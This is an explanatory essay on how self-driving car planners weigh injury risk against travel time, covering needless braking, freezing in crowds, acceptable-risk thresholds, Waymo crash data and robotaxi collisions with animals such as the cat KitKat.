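Suppose a car meets ten ambiguous objects an hour, such as shadows, bins and plastic bags. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it brakes needlessly once every 100 hours. If engineers lower the probability at which the car treats an object as a person, and the false-alarm rate rises to 5 percent, it brakes needlessly once every two hours. Someone who commutes for an hour each working day would go from two or three needless stops a year to one every other working day.

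Each stop can hurt someone, because the driver behind may hit the car or a standing passenger on a bus may fall. Over a million hours of driving, the higher false-alarm rate adds 490,000 needless stops. If one in 10,000 of them causes a minor injury, that makes 49 minor injuries. Suppose the lower threshold also lets the cars recognise 40 people they would otherwise have seriously injured. By a simple count, the extra caution injures nine more people than it saves. Rule 7 covers any personal injury, so on this count the caution defeats the rule's aim.

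But a simple count gives a stiff neck the same weight as a broken pelvis. The US Department of Transportation values a serious injury as highly as 35 minor ones, so the 40 serious injuries easily outweigh the 49 minor ones. By that measure, the extra caution would do more harm than good only if it took more than 35 × 10,000 = 350,000 needless stops to prevent one more serious injury. A car set to that limit would brake for almost anything. In light traffic, then, the risk of injury from braking is too small to limit the car's caution to a practical level, and its programming must also give some weight to the passengers' time.

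The car should be less ready to brake hard when a motorcyclist is following closely. If hard braking has a 1 percent chance of seriously injuring the motorcyclist, the car should brake hard only for an object that is more than 1 percent likely to be a person. A car with rear-facing sensors can adjust this threshold from one second to the next.

### Injuries from sudden braking

Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, had a problem similar to the motorcycle example. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, closed its investigation into sudden braking by Zoox's 258 cars with *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which concluded that the cars had contributed to four collisions. All four involved a vulnerable road user, and three caused an injury. Zoox conceded in its recall notice that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard".

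According to an NHTSA chronology, one of the cars braked hard for a cyclist beside it in Las Vegas in April 2024, and a motorcyclist who was apparently trying to overtake hit it from behind. Claims Journal (2025) described two faults behind the recall. The software could overreact to a cyclist in or near a crosswalk just after the car's light had turned green. It could also wrongly predict a collision when a motorcyclist or cyclist approached fast, and brake hard, which made a real collision more likely.

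*Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that Zoox had updated its software by November 2024, but some of its test drivers said the cars were still braking too hard in July 2026. Workplace records obtained by the news site TechCrunch list at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers from sudden braking and swerving in 2024 and 2025. *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) adds that a Waymo contractor reported 11 injuries for 2025, mostly from hard braking. One driver in Phoenix missed more than 150 days of work after a stop nobody could explain. Zoox drivers said their cars sometimes braked for debris that did not exist.

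These injuries are few compared with the tens of millions of miles that Waymo has driven with human operators, and not all of them came from false alarms. Some cars stopped because the whole driving system had shut down. Even justified braking can injure someone badly. In one case, a Waymo car braked for children in its path, which was surely right, and the test driver needed 175 days off work.

### Crash rates in 2025 and 2026

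If excess caution were a widespread danger, it should show up in rear-end collisions. Waymo publishes its crashes alongside an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. These are the crashes in which anyone was injured, whoever was at fault:

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
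|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| All types | about 1,020 | about 180 | −82% |

Rear-end collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, but only about a sixth of those expected from human drivers. Sudden braking could be part of the reason. A simpler explanation is that software can stop a car from hitting others but can do little to stop an inattentive driver from hitting it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* supports this explanation. It examined 78 Waymo crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and many involved serious mistakes by other drivers.

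Waymo's cars had about half as many rear-end injury crashes as expected, so any harm from their braking has not cancelled the benefit. Through December 2025, Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes overall was still 82 percent. Its reported reduction in serious-injury crashes was 92 percent, and had risen to 95 percent by June 2026. The company calculates these figures itself and acknowledges that no perfect comparison with human drivers exists. The journalist David Zipper is more sceptical. In *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (January 2026), he argued that nobody yet knows whether automated vehicles are safer.

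Robotaxis can also be not cautious enough. In November 2026, US regulators were investigating whether a software fix had stopped Waymo's cars from illegally passing stopped school buses, according to International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026). A month earlier, Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reported similar scrutiny of Tesla's speeds near schools. The same fleet can brake for debris that isn't there and drive past a stopped school bus, so making its cars more or less cautious in every situation would fix one fault and worsen the other.

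### Driving more and more slowly

A high weight on injury also slows the car when nothing is in its way. Suppose the risk of injury per kilometre rises with the square of the speed v, and the time per kilometre is proportional to 1/v. With a weight of W on injury, the cost of each kilometre is:

J = W · a · v² + b / v

Here a and b are constants. The cost is lowest when v³ = b / (2aW), so the best speed falls with the cube root of the weight. If the car drives at 50 km/h with a weight of 1, larger weights have these effects:

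| Weight on injury | Speed | Time per kilometre | Injury risk per kilometre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 km/h | 72 seconds | 100% |
| 8 | 25 km/h | 144 seconds | 25% |
| 1,000 | 5 km/h | 12 minutes | 1% |

The first increase in the weight on injury removes three quarters of the risk and adds 72 seconds, while the second removes most of the remaining risk and adds almost ten minutes. The relation between speed and risk is an assumption, but this pattern doesn't depend on the exact formula. Ranking injury strictly above time would set the speed to zero, since any movement carries some risk.

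### The freezing robot problem

In a crowd, a robot may stop even though its programmers want it to keep going. Once its surroundings become complex enough, its planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stands still or makes needless manoeuvres. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*.

A car that limits its total collision risk can get stuck near crowds. Suppose each pedestrian beside a street has a 0.5 percent chance of stepping in front of the car, and the planner is set to allow a total collision risk of 1 percent. The car can pass two pedestrians, with a total risk of just under 1 percent. With three, the risk is about 1.5 percent, so the car stops, and outside a school or a stadium it might not move for an hour.

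A planner that is unsure where people are going has to treat much of the street as possibly occupied, and the uncertain area grows the further ahead it looks. Better prediction shrinks that area but may not be enough to keep the vehicle moving. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, showed that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly where everyone will walk. If it treats those paths as fixed, a dense enough crowd leaves no gap. People get through such crowds because others make room for them. Two friends walking shoulder to shoulder will usually move apart for someone coming the other way, but a robot that doesn't expect this will plan as if they block its path.

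Trautman's solution was to predict the robot's path and everyone else's together, assuming they would all avoid one another. He tested it in a Caltech dining hall at lunchtime, in a study of 488 runs. With almost one person per square metre, his best planner did about as well as a human steering the robot by remote control. A planner that didn't expect cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In one run, a robot swerved so far to make way for people that it hit a wall.

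The lesson applies only partly to cars. A slow robot that wrongly predicts that someone will step aside may bump into them, but a car may kill them. Trautman's planner predicts less cooperation as it approaches a person who isn't yielding, but a car can use this method safely only at speeds from which it can still stop. Pedestrians may also behave differently around cars. Geisslinger and colleagues mention the worry that people will step out on purpose once they know that automated cars always stop. If so, people would learn not to make room for a very cautious car, and it would freeze more often.

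A car that stops in the road can also endanger people who are nowhere near it, for example by delaying an ambulance. A planner that looks only a few seconds ahead doesn't account for this risk. The OECD's *Waymo Robotaxis Cause Injuries and Disrupt Emergency Services in U.S. Cities* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, describes Waymo cars disrupting traffic and emergency services in San Francisco and Dallas. The entry is weak evidence, because an AI system wrote the summary and cars can obstruct a street for reasons other than caution.

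### Getting past a blocked lane

Cars sometimes get stuck because of rules that have little to do with injury. In Gerdes and Thornton's blocked-lane simulation, the car got stuck when the lane edges were hard limits but passed the obstacle when they were soft limits.

The penalties also determine which side the car uses. Where a bend hides oncoming traffic, the penalty for crossing the centre line stays high, so the car uses the shoulder, either without stopping or only after stopping and finding no other way forward. Human drivers already treat such rules as flexible, for example by crossing a double yellow line to get round a double-parked van.

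The simulated car moves again because the programmer relaxed the lane limits. The rule against collisions stayed strict. Gerdes and Thornton recommend this combination in general, with firm rules for avoiding collisions and weighted penalties for breaking traffic law or losing mobility. It is a good remedy for a car stuck behind a painted line.

The strict rule of putting human injury first applies to collisions that the car predicts, so it can't fully settle how cautious the car should be. A real car can never rule out a vehicle appearing in the oncoming lane. If it waited until the chance of that was zero, it would never overtake, so it needs an acceptable level of risk above zero.

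### Maximum acceptable risk

Geisslinger and colleagues call this level the *maximum acceptable risk*, R_max, and their planner exceeds it only when it has no better option. In their example, a car comes up behind cyclists on a road with oncoming traffic. Overtaking would exceed R_max and staying behind would not, so the car stays behind.

They don't give R_max a value, and think it should come from a social consensus among all road users. In their view, authorities already set such thresholds indirectly through speed limits and minimum following distances. They take the risk people accept from human drivers as a first indication of the value, but expect the public to demand much more safety from automated cars.

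The risk limit, R_max, can't be zero in practice. The planner predicts where people will be with bell-shaped probability curves that never reach zero, so every trajectory near another person would exceed the limit. The planner would then always be in its emergency mode, which counts only risk, and the car would mostly stand still. Any value above zero lets the car move by accepting some risk to people. Geisslinger and colleagues acknowledge this and ask how much risk society will accept "in exchange for mobility".

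It also matters whose risk the limit covers. The planner combines the risks to the automated car from all possible collisions, but it checks the risk to each other person separately. This helps to prevent freezing, because a crowd of pedestrians doesn't exceed the limit merely by being large. However, if the limit is 1 percent and the car passes 100 pedestrians who each have a 0.5 percent risk of injury, the chance that it injures somebody is 39 percent. A limit on the total risk would prevent this but bring back the freezing. Whoever sets R_max has to decide whether it applies to each person or to the total, as well as how high it should be.

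### May mobility count against injury at all?

Some people hold that mobility should never be weighed against injury. This is the idea behind Vision Zero, a road safety policy that Sweden adopted in 1997 and that Waymo's *Our Approach to Safety* endorses as an effort to eliminate traffic deaths and serious injuries. The best argument for this view is that a cost function with a fixed value for each second could let many tiny time savings outweigh a serious injury. If ten million passengers each save one second, they save 116 days in total. That total could outweigh a child's broken leg, though none of the passengers would notice the delay and the child gets none of the saved time.

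The opposing view is that all road traffic involves this trade-off. A speed limit of 10 km/h would save many lives, but hardly anyone proposes it. Even Vision Zero in practice allows speeds of about 30 km/h where cars and pedestrians mix, although slower impacts still severely injure pedestrians. Shai Shalev-Shwartz, chief technology officer of the driving-software company Mobileye, told Berk that the trade-off between safety and speed affects 99 percent of the moral questions about automated vehicles. On this view, a published number is better than one hidden in the code because people can object to it.

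Shalev-Shwartz also gives the other side some support, reporting that Mobileye's simulations had no accidents when every driver followed five rules, such as taking care where visibility is limited. But Waymo's crash reports describe many drivers who broke such rules, and programmers still have to decide what speed counts as "taking care."

Considering how mobility affects safety resolves part of the disagreement. Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for the human benchmark. Suppose extra caution halved Waymo's rate but made trips so slow that some passengers went back to human-driven cars. If more than about 10 percent of the miles shifted to those cars, total injury crashes would rise. This assumes that Waymo's comparison is accurate and that the passengers wouldn't take a train instead. Someone who refuses to trade injury for convenience can accept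 this argument, because mobility matters here only as a way to prevent injuries.

The remaining question is the value of time for its own sake, which the German commission did not settle. Its second rule puts protecting individuals above all other utilitarian considerations, but its third allows risks that technology can't remove, provided that automated cars do less harm overall than human drivers. Rule 7 ranks people above animals and property but doesn't mention time.

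The case for making the trade openly seems stronger, because any car that moves already accepts some risk in exchange for being useful. But the objection about the child should limit how much risk is acceptable. Most people are passengers on some days and pedestrians on others, so they share both the risk and the benefit. A child who only ever walks bears the risk without the benefit, which is a good reason to set a much lower limit near schools. It is also a reason not to let the companies set the limit. As Berk notes, a faster robotaxi can make more trips and more profit. Shalev-Shwartz himself thinks regulators should decide how they want traffic in their cities to behave.

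### Strict priority only in emergencies

A possible compromise is to weigh travel time in ordinary driving and give people strict priority only in an emergency. The planner of Geisslinger and colleagues works roughly like this, and the compromise fits rule 7, which applies only to unavoidable collisions. It also prevents most freezing, because the strict priority doesn't apply when the car has an acceptable path.

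The way a car drives in ordinary conditions largely determines which emergencies occur. Suppose a child runs out 15 metres ahead of a car that reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. At 40 km/h, the car stops about 2 metres short of the child. At 50 km/h, it hits her at about 27 km/h, even though it gives her absolute priority from the moment it detects her. The car chose the higher speed earlier, when its programming still gave some weight to saving 18 seconds per kilometre, so a strict priority that applies only once the emergency begins comes too late to prevent her injury.

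The compromise also requires a definition of an emergency. In this planner, the strict mode starts when no trajectory both avoids a predicted collision and keeps risk below R_max. If R_max is very low, the car treats ordinary traffic as an emergency and freezes. If it is high, the car keeps accepting risk to save time until a crash is close. The two sides of the mobility dispute will therefore still disagree about where to set R_max, but they will be arguing about a specific number.

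A cautious car may also brake for emergencies that don't exist. Zoox's software wrongly predicted a collision with a motorcyclist behind the car and braked hard when gentle driving would have been safest. A planner that ignores comfort in emergencies will brake hardest when it makes this kind of mistake. Its strict priority on preventing human injury therefore has to cover the passengers and the people behind the car, as well as anyone it detects in front, rightly or wrongly.

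## What do self-driving cars do when an animal is in the way?

A self-driving car programmed only to protect people would still avoid some animals, because hitting a large one can kill the people inside. The formula for speed changes in a collision shows part of the reason. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 90 km/h (25 metres per second) hits a standing animal, its speed changes as follows:

| Animal | Assumed mass | Change in the car's speed |
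|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 kg | 0.07 metres per second |
| Deer | 80 kg | 1.3 metres per second |
| Moose | 400 kg | 5.3 metres per second |

Hitting even the moose slows the car by only about a fifth. The greater danger is the moose's height, because the bumper strikes its legs and its body lands on the windscreen and roof. A deer can also come through the windscreen. A planner that estimates injuries only from speed changes would therefore underestimate the danger from both animals.

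In the United States, crashes with animals kill roughly 200 people a year and injure tens of thousands. Human drivers hit millions of animals a year, according to a Los Angeles Times article quoted on Slashdot, so well under one collision in a thousand kills a person. The death toll usually excludes crashes in which a driver swerves around the animal and hits something else.

Because of those crashes, road safety organisations usually advise drivers to brake and stay in their lane. A swerving car can hit a tree or oncoming traffic, and the animal may run the same way. The car can also roll over, as a Mercedes A-Class did in 1997 when Swedish journalists put it through their "moose test", a sudden swerve around an imaginary obstacle. Some advice makes an exception for moose, since hitting one can be worse than leaving the lane.

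Suppose a swerve has a 1 percent chance of seriously injuring somebody, hitting a moose has a 10 percent chance, and hitting a cat has practically none. A planner that counts only human injury swerves for the moose and runs over the cat. It would also run over the cat on an empty road where it could easily stop, because stopping takes time and it gives no weight to the cat. A car that avoids moose may therefore give no weight to animals, and how it treats cats on empty roads is better evidence of whether it does.

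### Waymo's policy on large and small animals

In 2024, David Margines, a director of product management at Waymo, told Berk that the company gives priority to "reducing injury-causing potential" for humans by avoiding large animals. For small ones, such as chipmunks and birds, its software takes into account that braking or swerving can itself be dangerous.

Both parts of this policy aim to protect people and are compatible with rule 7. German courts distinguish between deer and hedgehogs for much the same reason. But Margines didn't say how much a small animal counts when nobody is in danger, and his answer doesn't cover the harder cases Berk raised, such as foxes, porcupines and pets.

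The danger of braking for a small animal depends partly on how early the car recognises it. A car travelling at 50 km/h with a reaction time of 0.25 seconds can stop for a cat it recognises 40 metres ahead by braking at about 2.6 metres per second squared, which gives a driver behind a good chance to respond. If it recognises the cat at 20 metres, it has to brake at about 5.8 metres per second squared. Better detection can therefore remove the need to choose between protecting the cat and protecting the people in and around the car.

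Rule 7 allows harm to an animal only if it prevents personal injury, so it doesn't justify running over a cat when the car could have stopped without endangering anyone. A company that cites human safety after its car hits an animal has to show that sparing the animal would have put someone at risk.

### KitKat

The best-documented case is the death of KitKat, a cat that lived at Randa's Market in San Francisco. A Waymo car ran over him shortly before midnight on 27 October 2025. Three days later the company said he had "darted under our vehicle as it was pulling away".

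Security footage contradicted this. Mission Local (2025) reported that KitKat had been under the car, near its front right tyre, for about 25 seconds before it drove off. Two witnesses said he had also sat in front of it for five to eight seconds before that. A passer-by, Meg Brigman, crouched beside the car and tried to lure him out, but he moved further underneath, and the car pulled away after she stepped back.

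Waymo had already given the US road safety regulator a fuller account. Its November crash report, *Report 30270-12070* (NHTSA, 2025), describes the cat sitting partly under the stopped car and a pedestrian who appeared to be reaching for it. The car then left the kerb, and its rear right tyre hit the cat at 5 mph (8 km/h). Waymo spokeswoman Katherine Barna later said the company had left the pedestrian out of its public statement to avoid suggesting she was to blame, according to The New York Times' *How Kit Kat Was Killed* (2025).

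The car was standing at the kerb, and waiting would have delayed its passengers by a few seconds, so protecting the cat did not conflict with protecting people. The cause must therefore be what the software recognised, what it kept in memory, or how much weight it gave to the cat's safety.

Barna confirmed that Waymo's cars have no sensors underneath. Missy Cummings, who heads a robotics centre at George Mason University, told Mission Local that the cars lack "object permanence", the understanding that something still exists when it is out of sight. Her claim that they have no memory is too broad, since tracking software can keep a record of an object it no longer detects, but a lack of object permanence is a plausible explanation of this case. The crash report can't confirm that explanation. It describes the cat, but Waymo had watched the car's footage soon after the collision, so the description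 doesn't prove that the software had recognised the cat at the time.

The software's memory probably mattered more than the weight it gave to animals. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it estimated a 10 percent chance that driving off would kill the cat. With an animal weight of 0.0001, the expected harm is 10 millionths. If each second of delay counts as 0.1 millionths of harm, as in the example of the dog beside the road, the car should wait for up to 100 seconds. But if the software no longer has a record of the cat, it estimates the chance as zero, so the expected harm to the cat is zero at any weight.

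The car also failed to respond to Brigman's behaviour. She thinks a human driver would have stopped to ask what was wrong. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who specialises in automotive technology, told The New York Times that Waymo's cars predict people's movements well but probably couldn't recognise that someone crouching and looking under the car might signal a problem. The car apparently treated Brigman as an obstacle that had moved out of its path. She could have been reaching for a toddler, so fixing this fault would also protect people.

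Human drivers can't see under their cars either, and they kill hundreds of animals a year in San Francisco. Some drivers would surely have run over KitKat. But a driver can hear a shout or a knock on the window. The only official way for someone outside a Waymo to report a problem was to scan a code on the car and open a web page. Brigman wanted Waymo to add sensors under the car and a way for bystanders to communicate with it.

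### Dogs in the road

On 30 November 2025, about five weeks after KitKat's death, a Waymo car hit a small, unleashed dog in San Francisco's Western Addition. Ghanamma's *Elon Musk calls Waymo robotaxis ‘pet destroyers’* (2026), a repost of a Daily Mail article, reports that the dog suffered severe pelvic injuries and that its family had it put down.

It is harder to tell what went wrong this time. According to NHTSA's *Report 30270-13270* (2025), the car was travelling at 20 mph (32 km/h) when its front right side hit the dog in its lane. A car at that speed stops in about 9 metres if it reacts in 0.25 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. If the dog was visible from further away and no one was close behind, the car could have safely avoided hitting it, but the report doesn't include either detail.

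This report doesn't mention braking either. Waymo did mention it in NHTSA's *Report 30270-8632* (2024), which covers an August 2024 collision with a small dog that ran out between two parked cars. The company wrote that its car braked heavily and hit the dog just as the car was coming to a stop. The omission from the later report is suspicious but proves little, because these accounts are only a few sentences long.

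In Phoenix in May 2025, a domestic animal also entered the road from in front of a parked vehicle as a Waymo car was merging back into its lane (NHTSA's *Report 30270-10957*). The same thing happened in Austin that September, on a narrow street at 2:45 a.m., according to NHTSA's *Report 30270-11698* (2025). The Austin car was travelling at 16 mph (26 km/h), a speed at which a car needs about 6 metres to stop.

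If the animal in Austin had appeared 4 metres ahead, no car at that speed could have stopped for it, however it was programmed to weigh harm to animals, but a car travelling at 12 mph could have. Slowing down beside every row of parked vehicles would make trips longer, but it would also help the car stop for a child who runs out. The case for slowing down is strong on a narrow street at night with few people waiting behind.

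Companies tend to describe such collisions as beyond their control. In May 2023, a Waymo car killed a small dog in San Francisco (Guzman, 2023, *A Waymo driverless car hit and killed a ‘small dog’*). Waymo called the collision "unavoidable" in its official filing (Changing Lanes, *The Death of KitKat*). That may be true from the moment the dog appeared, but it doesn't settle whether the car should have approached more slowly.

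### The duck in Austin

*Self-Driving Car Runs Down Mother Duck Taking Care of Her Eggs* (Landymore, 2026) reports that a car from the self-driving company Avride killed a duck near her nest at Mueller Lake Park in Austin in spring 2026. A resident, Lewis Pierce, said the car "didn't slow down or hesitate at all" and drove on afterwards. He also said that someone was in the driver's seat with their hands off the wheel, and that the car had run a stop sign just before. Avride denied that the car had run a stop sign, saying its data showed complete stops at all the relevant signs.

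The company didn't dispute that its car had killed the duck. If Pierce's description is right, the car either failed to recognise the duck or recognised it and carried on. Better sensors or training data would help with the first fault, and giving animals more weight in the car's decisions would help with the second. The person in the driver's seat didn't prevent the collision, which suggests that a human supervisor is a poor safeguard for small animals.

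Avride began an investigation and temporarily kept its cars off the roads around the lake. This is a crude measure, but it works even if no one knows which fault was responsible. It adds only a short detour and spares the ducks without requiring any car to brake hard for them.

### Musk's grey kittens

In early October 2026, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, announced that the company's robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm. He said the main task left was to keep the cars from hitting pets after sunset, such as "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark." Popa (2026) noted in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night* that even the extended hours were shorter than the original ones, since the service had run until midnight when it opened in June 2025.

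If this was the real reason for the limit, Tesla was giving up revenue to avoid killing kittens, an unusually clear case of a company putting a price on animals' lives. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*, doubted that it was. The sun was setting in Austin just after 7 pm, so the streets were no darker at 11 pm than at 10. Shorter hours do mean the cars meet fewer animals in the dark, but poor night vision would also be a reason to worry about people. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, reported that US regulators were already investigating 3.2 million Teslas over crashes in poor visibility.

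Tesla's cars rely on cameras, which need some contrast between an animal and the road. Waymo's newest cars have 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars. Lidar doesn't need that contrast, so it can detect a grey kitten on grey tarmac. Musk maintains that cameras can see very well in the dark with the right software, while Waymo's Dmitri Dolgov has argued that camera-only systems stop getting safer too early. Lidar should make Waymo's cars better at detecting animals in the road at night, although a Waymo car with lidar still killed the cat KitKat.

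Musk then said that cars from Tesla's rival Waymo "run over a lot of pets", though he allowed that the company might have improved. He was speaking in a livestreamed interview that Price (2026) covered in *Elon Musk calls Waymo cars ‘pet destroyers’*. He also said that Tesla had solved its own problem and would release an update, but he didn't give a date or any data.

Crash reports don't support the comparison between Waymo and Tesla. Between July 2025 and July 2026, Waymo reported at least nine crashes with animals, six of them domestic, while Tesla reported one, according to Ghanamma. Tesla's crash involved a robotaxi with a human supervisor. Waymo had roughly 4,000 driverless cars, while Tesla's driverless fleet in Austin had shrunk to about 17 by August 2026. If those 17 cars hit animals as often per car as Waymo's, they would have about 0.04 crashes a year, or none in about 96 percent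 of years. This estimate is rough because the fleets changed size during the period, but the lack of reported animal crashes among so few driverless Teslas is almost no evidence of how well they avoid animals.

Tesla's cars have hit animals too. In September 2025, a Model Y in Austin struck a dog that ran into the street at night, Linternaute reported in *Elon Musk dit que Tesla travaille à empêcher les robotaxis de renverser* (2026).

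### What the crash figures leave out

No Kill Advocacy Center's *Waymo hits a dog* counts at least 14 collisions between Waymo's cars and animals from mid-2021 to late 2025, five of which killed the animal. These totals are small for a fleet that has driven hundreds of millions of miles, and they are probably too low. A car may not detect that it has hit a squirrel, and people are unlikely to report a dead stray. In June 2025 the regulator also narrowed its reporting rules, bringing them closer to the standard for crashes that police record.

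The official categories don't show what happens to the animals. The form's injury entry is for people, so the report on KitKat lists no injuries even though its description states he died. The dog in the Western Addition is recorded as "Property Damage". Anyone who wants to count dead animals has to read the descriptions one by one.

It also isn't yet possible to compare self-driving cars fairly with human drivers. Companies must report crashes but not the miles they drive, according to *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* from IIHS, the US insurers' research institute. Waymo publishes its mileage anyway, but most people who hit a cat or a squirrel never file a report, so there is no reliable human rate to compare with Waymo's. Waymo does much better than human drivers on crashes that injure people, but this doesn't show that it is better at sparing animals, because a car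 can protect people very well while giving no weight to small animals.

### Proposals after KitKat's death

Jackie Fielder, a member of San Francisco's Board of Supervisors, called for legislation to let counties vote on whether to ban self-driving cars, The Washington Times (2025) reported. A 2024 state bill would have let cities regulate the cars, according to KQED.

Banning self-driving cars would be a poor way to protect cats, because human drivers, who also kill animals, would take over many of the trips. There are better arguments for local control, such as preventing robotaxis from blocking fire engines, and a city could also use it to keep them away from a lake in nesting season, as Avride did voluntarily.

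Rules about sensors address the problem more directly. A New Jersey bill would require robotaxis to carry two kinds of sensor besides cameras, which would help them detect grey kittens but not necessarily a cat under a parked car. KitKat's owner, Mike Zeidan, suggested putting sensors on the car's underside to detect cats there.

Regulators could also learn much more from the crashes that companies already report if they asked on the form when the software first detected the animal, what it identified the animal as, whether the car braked, and whether anyone was close behind. An investigator could then usually tell whether the car never detected a dog or detected it and drove on, and could check whether sparing the dog would have endangered anybody.
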